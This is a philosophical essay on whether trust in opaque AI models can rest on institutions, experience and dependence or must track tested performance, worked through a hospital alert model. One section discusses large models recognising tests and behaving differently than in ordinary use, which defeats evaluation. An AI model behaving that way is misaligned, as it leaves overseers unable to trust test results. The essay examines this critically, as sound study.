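# Can Trust in Opaque AI Models Rest on Institutions, Past Experience and Dependence Instead of Verified Performance?

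## What trust, reliance and opacity mean

Philosophers have mostly written about trust between people. AI models now help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed, which raises the question of whether the same notion fits a person's attitude to a machine and, if so, what would make that attitude reasonable. The question is hard to answer because most people who depend on these models can neither inspect nor test them. Many of the models are *opaque*, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot follow how they get from input to output. Defenders of a relational account hold that trust in an opaque model can still be reasonable because it rests on relations among people, institutions and the technology. Defenders of a performance-based account reply that only evidence of how well the model does its task, chiefly test results, can warrant trust in it.

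An imaginary hospital has bought a model to flag patients who may be deteriorating. The model calculates a score from each patient's pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results, and alerts the doctor on duty when the score passes a threshold. Nobody at the hospital can explain how the model calculates the score.

Four people have a stake in whether the model works, and each has different evidence. The patient, who is recovering from an operation, knows that the hospital treated her well two years ago and that it employs licensed doctors. A nurse has told her that a computer monitors patients at night. She has seen no figures and is in no position to ask for a ward without the model. The doctor has worked with the alerts for eight months. He remembers several that were right and a bad run of false alarms, but he has kept no count and seldom hears about patients the model missed.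 The hospital's purchaser has a contract and a report of tests on patients at other hospitals. The developer has the code, the training data and the full test results, but has never visited the ward.

All four rely on the model. *Reliance* means acting on the expectation that something will perform as needed, without needing to be certain that it will. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry adopts, holds that relying on something happening means planning around the supposition that it will happen. The purchaser may privately doubt the model but still relies on it by cutting the number of night-time checks.

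Most philosophers take *trust* to be reliance plus a further element, but they dispute what that element is. *Trustworthiness* consists of the properties that make a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is also usually specific to a task. The patient trusts the doctor to come when an alert sounds, but she might not trust him to manage her savings.

### What turns reliance into trust

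The usual test for telling trust from reliance comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People who trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, while people who merely rely can only be disappointed. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. People can also keep relying after they stop trusting. Shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food at the local shop may have to go on buying there, and they will then rely on the new security guards instead of other people's decency.

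Suppose the model fails to flag the patient and she comes to harm. If the cause was a sensor that had slipped off her finger, she was unlucky. But if the purchaser had read figures showing that the model often missed patients like her, and bought it anyway because the price was low, she has good reason to feel betrayed by the purchaser. Whether she could ever have good reason to feel betrayed by the software itself is a separate dispute.

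Baier's test sorts most cases well, but not all. Parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting misuse but hoping the gesture will encourage responsibility, seem to trust without being open to much betrayal. The test also doesn't explain when feeling betrayed is justified, which matters because people sometimes fail us by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics raised this objection to Holton, who built a readiness to feel betrayed into the definition of trust. A theory of what trust adds to reliance has to say what the trusting person was entitled to expect.

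For Baier, trust involves good will. To trust someone is to accept that they could harm you, while being confident that they will not want to. Karen Jones, in early work, added that the trusted person must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. This account fits a patient's trust in a doctor she has come to know, but fits less well her trust in a night-shift doctor who has never met her. Critics object that we trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything for us. One could broaden "good will" to include conscientiousness and professional pride, but Jones later concluded that the term would then mean only some positive motive or other, and she gave up the theory.

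Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment rather than motive. On her view, to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their reason for doing so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work and lets you eat the leftovers. You rely on the leftovers, but you have no complaint on a day when there are none. If the two of you regularly eat together and the colleague has discussed tomorrow's menu with you, an apology starts to be appropriate if there is no food. Commitments can come with a role, so the theory fits hospitals well, where the night doctor has a commitment to the patient simply by being on duty.

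Andrew Kirton gives a counterexample to the idea that we trust people only to keep their commitments. An enlisted sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted the rescuers to ignore their standing duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first, and the sailor felt betrayed. If he was right to feel betrayed, we can also trust people to break a commitment.

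Russell Hardin's theory relies less on people's good nature. He argues that I trust you when I can expect you to treat my interests as part of your own because you want our relationship to continue. He calls this *encapsulated interest*. It fits the developer and the purchasing hospital fairly well, since the developer wants the contract renewed and so has a reason to care whether the hospital is satisfied. The patient is in a weaker position because she has no continuing relationship with the developer, and her interests matter to the firm only as far as the hospital presses them. The standard objection is that Hardin describes reliability rather than trustworthiness. For example, an employer might treat the women on his staff well only so that they stay and he can go on daydreaming about them. He wants the relationship to continue, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

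The choice between these theories affects whom or what the patient could trust. If trust depends on good will, the patient's trust would be in individual doctors and nurses. If it depends on commitment, it could be in anyone with a role, and perhaps in the hospital as an organisation. Philosophers disagree about whether organisations can be trusted in the full sense. Jones's early account allows it, because firms and government bodies have wills in a generous sense of the word. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, expect no great difficulty in extending trust from individuals to bodies such as the World Health Organization. Hawley was sceptical, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups, as Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups*. If she was right, much of what people call trust in a hospital is reliance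 on it.

Some theorists hold that to trust someone is only to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, and to rely on them accordingly. Jones calls these risk-assessment views. Most philosophers of trust reject them because they erase the distinction between trust and mere reliance, which those philosophers set out to explain. But this notion of trust is the easiest to apply to machines, since we can estimate the risk of failure for a model as well as for a person. Disputes about "trust in AI" sometimes arise only because one side uses this notion and the other uses a more demanding one.

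### Three sources of opacity

The four people at the hospital are in the dark for different reasons, and an expert could help with only some of them.

One reason the purchaser may be unable to learn how the model computes its score is that the developer treats the method as a trade secret. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, mentions the similar case of a loan applicant whose bank will not reveal details of its algorithms. Without access, even a professor of computer science would learn no more than the applicant. If the firm discloses the method, voluntarily or because a court or regulator compels it, an expert can examine it.

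Another obstacle is lack of expertise. Even with the complete code, the doctor would not understand the system. This is the obstacle that an expert can remove, either by teaching him or by understanding the system on his behalf. This kind of opacity is common in science, where few of the people who use a complicated instrument know how it works. As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted view, relying on the instrument is acceptable as long as somebody understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.

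Some opacity remains even without secrecy or ignorance, and no human expert can remove it. Humphreys (2008) describes it in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which gives two definitions. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being that person is. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Koskinen argues that many machine-learning systems are now similarly opaque, to their developers as well as their users. The developer of the hospital's model could print out every number in it and still be unable to follow how those numbers turn one patient's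 readings into an alert.

Essential opacity may be less absolute than its name suggests, however. Both definitions depend on who is asking and on what counts as a relevant element. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, extends this, arguing that opacity is a relation between a system and a particular person with particular interests. A doctor who wants to know only which reading set off an alert may get an answer even when an engineer who wants the whole computation cannot. On Greif's reading, essential opacity means that people have no realistic way around their limits, not that transparency is logically impossible. Humphreys similarly allows that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions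 to equations that only a computer can work through at present.

Researchers also disagree about whether the problem is essential. Work on "explainable AI" treats it as a technical difficulty that better tools can reduce, for instance by building a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and shows which inputs mattered. Koskinen raises the serious concern that, while the original stays opaque, nobody can guarantee that the simpler model shows how the original reached its result.

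Human thinking can be opaque too. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many of our own brain processes are closed to us even where we can track their inputs and outputs, and that scholars of mind and society recognised such processes long ago. A doctor who glances at a patient and feels that something is wrong may be unable to say what he noticed. Opacity alone therefore cannot justify trusting his hunch but not the model's score. Any justification has to come from something else about him, such as his record or his accountability for his decisions.

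### What trust rests on and what would justify it

The question "Why does the patient trust the model?" can be descriptive or normative. The descriptive question is what her trust in fact rests on, and interviews or surveys could settle it. No survey of patients can settle the normative question, which is what would justify her trust.

Durán and Pozzi discuss the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification, until a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her as a competent professional. A correct description of their trust would presumably mention her title and position, but neither made her competent.

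The normative question has two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *justified* trust, for which the person has good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, in which the trusted party really is trustworthy. Alemi's patients may have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. Most people have no better evidence about their psychiatrist than the title and the post, and it would be harsh to call them all unreasonable.

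The hospital can go wrong in the same way. The patient might say she is content to sleep while a computer watches her because a good hospital would not use it if it did not work. That may accurately describe her trust. But if the purchaser chose the model because it came bundled with the records software, and never asked whether the test results from other hospitals would hold on these wards, then her trust still rests on the hospital's judgment, but the decision to adopt the model is almost no evidence of whether it works. She may be justified, given the little she knows, but her trust is not well-grounded.

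Given this distinction, defenders of relational accounts must show that people ought to trust models because of the surrounding organisations, or because earlier technologies served them well, and not only that they do. Every patient in the country could trust a model for these reasons, and it would still be an open question whether they should. Defenders of performance-based accounts can admit that patients never read validation reports without weakening their position, but they must explain how a report held by the purchaser could justify the trust of a patient who has never heard of it.

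Relational accounts base trust in an opaque model on institutions, past experience or dependence. The argument from institutions is that a patient may trust the model because organisations she has reason to trust built, checked or adopted it under enforced rules. The argument from past experience is that her dealings with hospitals, doctors and earlier devices give her reason to expect this one to serve her as well or as badly as they did. The argument from dependence is that she already needs other people and their instruments for things she cannot check herself, and trust can be a reasonable way of living with that need. The competing performance-based account is that trust is warranted only so far as it tracks how well the model has been shown to do its task. The goal is then *calibrated trust*, which is trust whose strength matches the system's performance.

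## Trust based on measured performance

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on automation in aircraft and factories. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, brings that research together and defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition doesn't require good will or commitment, so it applies to a machine as easily as to a colleague. People can trust a machine so much that they leave it tasks it does badly, or so little that they go without useful help.

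Lee and See thought trust should match a system's capability overall, but also differ noticeably where capability differs, which they called *resolution*, and attach to particular functions and circumstances, which they called *specificity*. Suppose the hospital's model does well on surgical patients but badly on patients with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen levels are often low anyway. A doctor who trusts every alert to the same moderate degree may have the right level of trust on average, but too little for the surgical patients and too much for those with lung disease.

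The case for judging a model by its performance is that a patient needs an alert if she deteriorates, and the hospital's reputation does not help her if the model fails to raise one. Nobody can tell by inspecting an opaque model whether it would raise the alert, so the best available evidence is how it has performed on similar patients. Reputation and certificates matter only to the extent that they accompany good performance, and the career of Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, shows that they may not.

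### Contracts and warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, turned this line of thought into definitions. They say a person trusts a model *contractually* if she believes it can keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. They took the idea from Hawley and other philosophers of commitment. The contract need not be legal, but anyone who discusses trust in a model has to state what it is. A model can be trustworthy with respect to one contract, such as "flags most patients who deteriorate", but not another, such as "works as well for women as for men".

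A contract about correctness need not require a high average score. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If a doctor learns that it is nearly always right about patients under sixty, he can rely on it for them and ignore it for everyone else. The model's accuracy has not changed, but the doctor can now anticipate when it will be right. For Jacovi and colleagues, the purpose of trust is to make such anticipation possible.

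They call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this with an intervention that makes the model worse, to see whether the trust falls. A user who trusts a model because its screens look professional will still trust it after its predictions deteriorate, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. If the developer quietly replaced the hospital's model with one that raised alerts at random, the patient would trust it just as much. By this test, her trust is unwarranted unless somebody at the hospital would notice the change and act on it.

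Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion can give a non-expert warranted trust, although they add that whether the expert deserves trust is a question about people and not about AI. Such opinions matter because few people could evaluate a model themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that evaluation takes statistical and computational skills that nobody can reasonably expect of the people a model is used to judge, so most of them learn of test results, if at all, from others.

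The definitions are weak when a contract is only implicit, because a user may believe that a model will keep to a contract it has never been tested against. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that contractual trust does not imply appropriate trust. To be appropriate, trust must also be warranted, which for an opaque model depends on the quality of the testing.

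### Accuracy without explanation

If performance is what counts, a doctor doesn't need to know how a model works. Alex John London defended this conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He pointed out that medicine already routinely uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium because trials have shown that it helps, although neither they nor researchers can explain why. Doctors also bled their patients for centuries on the basis of a theory. In a passage quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, London adds that rigorous testing is often a better guide to causes than the theories meant to explain its results.

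The argument extends an accepted medical practice to opaque models. Doctors are justified in giving a treatment if good trials show that it works, even when its mechanism is unknown. Likewise, if good trials have shown that an opaque model is accurate, its opacity is not enough reason to refuse it.

Critics dispute the comparison between drugs and models. The same review of the debate argues against London that a drug's effects usually carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, while a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. This seems right. Lithium is the same substance everywhere and human bodies vary only within limits, whereas a model's results depend on how a hospital records its data and who its patients are. But this difference is not a reason to demand an explanation. An account of how the model computes its score would not show the purchaser how often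 the score is right on his own wards. He would need a trial on those wards, which is the kind of evidence London was asking for.

### From a test report to an alert

Even a good test report is easy to misread. Reports on medical models often give a model's *sensitivity*, the share it flags among patients who deteriorate, and its *specificity*, the share it does not flag among patients who do not deteriorate. Suppose the hospital's model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the doctor wants to know how likely an alert is to be right.

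The report alone cannot tell him, because the answer also depends on how many of his patients deteriorate. On a general ward the figure might be 2%. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate and the model will flag 16 of them. It will also flag 5% of the other 980, which is 49 patients. That makes 65 alerts, of which 16 are right, or about 25%. On a ward for sicker patients, where 20% deteriorate, the model will flag 160 of the 200 who do and 40 of the 800 who don't, so 80% of its alerts are right. In general:

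share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where *prevalence* is the share of patients who deteriorate. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from ward to ward, which the purchaser would have to check.

If the doctor's eight months of experience come from the general ward, three in four of the alerts he sees are false even when the model performs exactly as reported. The chance that any five alerts in a row are all false is about one in four. Such a run is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped working, and a doctor who starts to ignore the model because of it no longer matches his trust to its performance.

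Overall accuracy is no better a guide to whether an alert is right. The model is right for 94.7% of patients on the general ward and 92% on the other ward, so its accuracy is slightly lower where its alerts are far more dependable. A model that never raised an alert would be right for 98% of patients on the general ward. The doctor there should trust an alert enough to check on the patient, but not enough to conclude that the patient is deteriorating.

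### Measures of appropriate reliance

Experiments can test whether people adjust their behaviour in this way. Many researchers have asked participants how much they trust a model, but the answers are a poor guide to what participants do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most from 2023 to 2025, that measured *appropriate reliance* directly. In this literature, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants first made a decision alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their decision.

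The simplest measures count *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice. They include cases in which the person already agreed with the model, so a doctor who had already made the same mistake as the model counts as over-relying on it, although its advice did not influence him. Ten of the studies therefore followed an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which considers only disagreements. Among cases where people began wrong and the model was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which they switch to the model's answer. Among cases where they began right and the model was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which they keep their own answer.

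Suppose a doctor and a model judge the same 100 patients. Both are right about 70 and both are wrong about 5. Only the model is right about another 15, and only the doctor is right about the other 10. If the doctor always follows the model, he makes 85 correct decisions, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. If he always ignores it, he makes 80, and the two scores are reversed. If he follows the model in 12 of the 15 cases where only it is right, and keeps his own judgment in 8 of the 10 where only he is right, he scores 80% on both measures and makes 90 correct decisions, more than he or the model would have made alone. Final accuracy, which 16 of the studies reported, would show that he did well, but not how often he was right to follow the model or to overrule it.

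Two further studies used an approach from Cabitza and colleagues, which measures whether the model's influence made the final decision better or worse. Raees and Papangelis find no consensus among these approaches. The evidence on how to improve reliance is also mixed. Techniques that made people think before accepting advice helped in some experiments, as did a second opinion. Explanations that pointed to similar examples or influential features had no clear effect, which gives some support to London's view that we should not insist on explanation.

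These results may not carry over to a hospital. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, often online workers with little at stake, and seven used a simulated model. The measures also require somebody to know the right answer in every case. An experimenter knows it, but a doctor who seldom hears about the patients a model missed cannot work out or improve his own relative AI reliance.

### Computational reliabilism

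Even a doctor who relies on a model appropriately may wonder whether he is justified in *believing* a particular output. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, answered this question for computer simulations with a view they call *computational reliabilism*. Because of what Humphreys calls essential opacity, nobody could justifiably believe the result of any large simulation if they first had to check every step of the calculation. Durán and Formanek concluded that the justification has to come from outside the calculation.

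Durán and Formanek drew on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek apply the same idea to computer simulations, so that a person is justified in believing a proposition about a simulation's results if the belief comes from that simulation and the simulation is reliable.

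Whether a model's output justifies believing p depends largely on what p is. On the general ward, where a quarter of alerts are right, inferring "this patient is deteriorating" from an alert produces mostly false beliefs, so the belief is unjustified. On the ward for sicker patients, the same inference produces true beliefs four times out of five. The belief that a flagged patient is at higher risk than an unflagged one is justified on both wards. Strictly, then, a model is reliable or unreliable only for a particular use in a particular place.

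Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, because they want to make sense of the effort scientists put into checking their methods. They require a researcher who vouches for a simulation to have reasons to think that the methods of checking it are reliable. This starts a chain of reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends.

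What gives a simulation its claim to reliability? In 2018 they named four sources. Scientists can compare the program with its mathematics and its results with the world, see whether different models give the same result, look at how similar methods have fared before, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*:

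- **Technical performance** covers accuracy and error rates, along with how developers collected the data and how they tested and maintained the system.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers how well the system fits established scientific knowledge, and the expertise of the people who built and use it.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers the debates, replications and other exchanges through which scientists and the wider public come to accept or reject a system.

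Durán argues for looking beyond accuracy, using the example of a model that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photographs, some of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The model scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original labels. Durán holds that the model's results still do not justify believing that someone is a criminal. Crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and accepted science does not connect it with facial features such as the shape of a mouth.

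The social indicator complicates the contrast between performance and relations because it brings scientific communities and regulators into a theory meant to justify belief by reliability. Durán and Pozzi illustrate it with BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, which identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system then advised caution for those patients. Durán and Pozzi also count independent testing by authorities such as the US Food and Drug Administration as part of this indicator.

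Computational reliabilism is still not a relational account, because it counts a debate or an approval as evidence of reliability only if it makes errors more likely to come to light. A regulator who approved every model would provide no such evidence, however much the public respected the office. But once the evidence includes what communities and regulators have done, somebody has to judge whether they did it well, which can't be determined from the model's test scores. Koskinen argues that AI-based science still lacks a satisfactory account of this kind of dependence, and does not think computational reliabilism supplies one.

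*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) brings the theory closer to actual use by proposing *complementarity* as a further indicator. A doctor and a model are complementary if they do better together than either does alone, as in the example with 90 correct decisions.

### Rare failures and missing indicators

Durán and Pozzi are sympathetic to computational reliabilism but raise two objections to it. One concerns rare but grave failures. Suppose a cancer model that is nearly always right tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The model still counts as reliable, because reliability depends on how often it is right. It is unclear whether doctors may keep using it as before or must first reconsider the conditions under which it works.

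Defenders can reply that a grave error should have its own contract, with a much lower permitted rate, but it is then hard to show that the model meets it. If a model fails at an unknown rate p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Passing 300 tests without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests, also without a failure. One failure among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

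If a failure can occur only in patients who deteriorate, only those patients count as tests. On the general ward, where 2% deteriorate, the developer would have to monitor about 15,000 patients to observe 300 who do, and about 1.5 million to observe 30,000. The tests must also be independent, which 300 readings from ten patients are not. Few hospitals will ever have this much evidence for a single model. A performance-based account can accept this limit. It implies that trust that a model has no very rare failures should stay weak, whatever its overall score, and that the ward should keep its other safeguards.

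The other objection is that people rarely have all the indicators that bear on a system, so the few they do have carry too much weight. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few". The hospital's purchaser has little more than a test report from elsewhere. He might judge the model differently if he also knew the developer's record of past faults or the opinion of nurses who had used it. Durán's account of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, shows how many kinds of evidence can be missing. An average accuracy figure would not have revealed that the developers had tested the software poorly, that its error messages were cryptic, that the operators lacked training, or that the machine had no backup mechanism to catch a software fault.

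Durán and Pozzi's answer is to gather as many and as varied indicators as possible, many of which, they point out, are independent of one another. They leave open how many are enough, and Durán offers no general way to weigh one indicator against another. All judgment from incomplete evidence has this problem, but it is more pressing here because the developer, who has the most to gain from a favourable selection of evidence, usually also has the most evidence.

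### Changed conditions

Jacovi and colleagues list requirements that must hold before test results can support trust, and any of them can fail. The test data must represent the cases the model will be used on and be labelled correctly, conditions must not change much after testing, and the measure must capture the contract.

*Dataset shift* occurs when a model performs worse because the data it receives no longer resemble the data used to develop it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. A hospital might replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people might move into the district and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity might fall ill with a rare condition, leading many more people to come in and ask about it. Moving a model to a new location can have the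 same effect. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' judgment. This disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, but the developer's claims about its success in the United States were plainly no substitute for local evidence.

The usual reply is to keep measuring the model's performance and update the model when performance drops. This works only if the hospital can find out what happened to its patients, but when a doctor responds to a correct alert in time and the patient recovers, the record may look the same as it would after a false alarm. Ferrario and colleagues, whose definition Durán and Pozzi discuss, define trusting a system as relying on it without monitoring it. By that definition, a hospital that measured constantly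 would be relying on its model but not trusting it.

Doctors learn from experience when to believe a model, and an update can make what they have learned out of date. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and models until the people had adjusted. Bansal's group proposed a *compatibility score*, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right about 90 patients in 100 and the new one is right about 93, including 84 of the original 90. The new version is more accurate overall, but its compatibility score is 93%, and a doctor who relies on it as he rightly relied on the old one will be misled about the other six patients.

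Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for the inability to say why an updated model differs from its previous version. He argues that testing the new version does not solve the problem, because what matters for patients is how well the doctor and model perform together. *Data over dialogue* (2025) likewise holds that patients' safety depends on how users respond to a model's outputs as well as on its accuracy. This is a strong criticism of testing models in isolation, but a much weaker one of performance-based accounts in general, which can require tests of the doctor and model working together, repeated after every update.

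Hatherley also doubts that doctors can use reliability to decide clearly what to do when they disagree with a model. If the model were simply more reliable, the doctor should defer to it. But it may be more reliable across the whole population and less reliable for patients with a particular disease, or in one district, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. The natural choice is the narrowest group that resembles the patient and has enough cases to measure, but narrow groups have few cases, and by the 3/n rule a few dozen cases can establish little.

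### Tests that measure something else

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test cases for comparing models. It has *construct validity*, a term from psychology, if it measures what it claims to measure. Wu and Zhang's photographs had little construct validity. They labelled people "criminal" if they had a record of being convicted or sought by the police. A model could score highly on that label by detecting something quite different, such as how the two sets of photographs were taken, although Wu and Zhang tried to rule out such explanations.

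The hospital's model could have the same problem, though less obviously. The developer needs a label for patients who deteriorated, and the only one in the records might be "transferred to intensive care". But transfers depend partly on whether a bed is free and how insistent the patient's family is. A model could predict transfers very well and still miss patients who became just as ill but were not transferred.

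Jacovi and colleagues give fairness as an example of a concept that no single measure fully captures. One formal measure requires similar treatment of similar individuals, another requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, and a third requires equal error rates. Each covers part of what people mean by fairness, and no model can satisfy all three at once. A developer who reports that a model "passed the fairness test" has therefore chosen one meaning of the word, perhaps without noticing.

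A model can also do well on a valid label for a bad reason. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, mention "Clever Hans" predictions, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. They also point out that alterations to an input too small for a person to see can drastically change a model's answer. They concede that extensive testing may reduce the need to understand a model, but they worry that nobody has a clear way to judge when test evidence is sufficient and diverse enough.

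These problems can be answered with better measurement. Jacovi and colleagues note that developers can design test sets for particular contracts, for instance by comparing results across racial groups or by including cases where a model that relies on a shortcut should fail. That is a fair reply, since a flawed test is no argument against testing. But it means that a score alone cannot show that the test measured the right thing. Somebody has to decide what "deterioration" or "fair" should mean on this ward, and that takes medical and moral judgment that no benchmark supplies.

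### Models that recognise tests

The argument so far assumes that a model treats test cases and real cases alike. That assumption is safe for the hospital's model, because it receives the same kinds of numbers in both settings and nothing marks a case as a test. It is not safe for large general-purpose models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes mentions that the case may be a test.

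A model's ability to recognise a test is harmless unless the model then behaves differently. If it does, good results show only how it behaves in tests. Thirty thousand tests without a failure would no longer support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use, because the tests would not be representative of ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would not help, as they would if the problem were a shortage of evidence.

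Evaluators can respond by making tests harder to tell from ordinary use, by sampling what the model does after release, or by examining its internal workings for signs that it treats tests and ordinary use differently. The first two fit an account that bases trust on performance. The third gives up some of that account's appeal, because London's argument and computational reliabilism were both meant to show that people could trust a model without examining its internal workings. A defender could reasonably reply that the inspection only checks whether the tests are good, but performance evidence for these models would then depend on a degree of understanding that researchers do not yet have.

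### Knowledge in the single case

Suppose none of these problems arises and the doctor knows the model is highly reliable. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that he may still lack knowledge about the individual patient. In their example, an opaque model correctly predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return, and the doctor believes the prediction. But AI systems sometimes malfunction, and because this one is opaque, he could not tell if it had done so here. They conclude that, given how much is at stake, he was lucky to end up with a true belief and therefore does not have knowledge.

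They base the argument on a version of the *safety condition*, which many philosophers accept and which says that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. In their version, whether the belief could easily have been false is assessed from the doctor's own perspective, and his evidence that the model is generally reliable does not rule out a malfunction today. Similarly, somebody who holds one lottery ticket out of a million can be almost certain that it will lose, yet many philosophers would deny that she knows it before the draw.

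One reply is that the argument would also rule out knowledge from most blood tests. Doctors cannot personally check those either, yet it would be surprising if they never knew a patient's potassium level. Schmidt and colleagues could answer that laboratories run control samples and can repeat a doubtful test by another method, so a malfunction is more likely to be noticed. If that is the relevant difference, their argument applies only to models that lack such checks, and a hospital could address it by running the model every day on cases with known answers or by comparing it with a second model that works differently.

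Another reply is that the doctor may not need knowledge. *Beyond Automation* asks whether a model's probability can reasonably count as knowledge "for this decision, in this patient, under these conditions". On the general ward it cannot, since three alerts in four are false, but the doctor should still check the patient. A visit takes a few minutes, and a one-in-four chance that the patient is deteriorating justifies it. The objection has more force when the decision is hard to reverse, as when a patient with breast cancer goes without chemotherapy because a model predicted low risk. But before there were models, doctors made such decisions from averages over past patients, and those averages did not give them knowledge of the individual case either. They could, however, question the reasoning, notice something unusual about the patient and adjust the estimate. An opaque model makes that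 harder, and better measured accuracy only partly makes up for it.

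## Whether a model can be trusted, or only the people behind it

Measured accuracy can tell a doctor how far to rely on an opaque model. If trust takes more than reliance, it is a separate question whether he or his patient can also *trust* the model, and several philosophers have answered that nobody can. Their argument has two premises:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect something that only an agent can provide, such as good will or the fulfilment of an obligation for which they are responsible.
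2. A model has no good will and cannot be responsible for what it does.

It follows that people can rely on a model but cannot trust it.

Hatherley (2020) applies the argument to medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI*. Patients can trust a doctor because of her motives or obligations, but a model has neither. Hardin, who explained trust by encapsulated interest, wrote that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton" in the usual sense, even one designed to serve his interests.

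Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, divides trust into five parts: confidence in the other party, belief in its competence, vulnerability to its actions, the possibility of being betrayed by it, and the expectation that it will act from good will or a sense of commitment. The first three can apply to a person's relationship with a model. But a model cannot betray anyone, because nothing matters to it, even if a programmer has made it express concern. Nor can it take on a commitment, because that requires judging whether to keep it. For example, a friend who has promised to keep a secret should break the promise on learning that the secret is a kidnapping.

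The claim that models lack good will and responsibility is fairly secure for the hospital's model, which only calculates a score. Ryan limits the argument to such narrow systems. General-purpose models that converse and carry out long tasks look more like agents, and people may come to disagree about whether these models have motives. Holding the models responsible would still be hard. *AI & Global Governance* (Bryson, 2018) points out that legal penalties deter people because losing liberty, property or status makes them suffer, and that nobody could build an AI system that penalties would deter in the same way.

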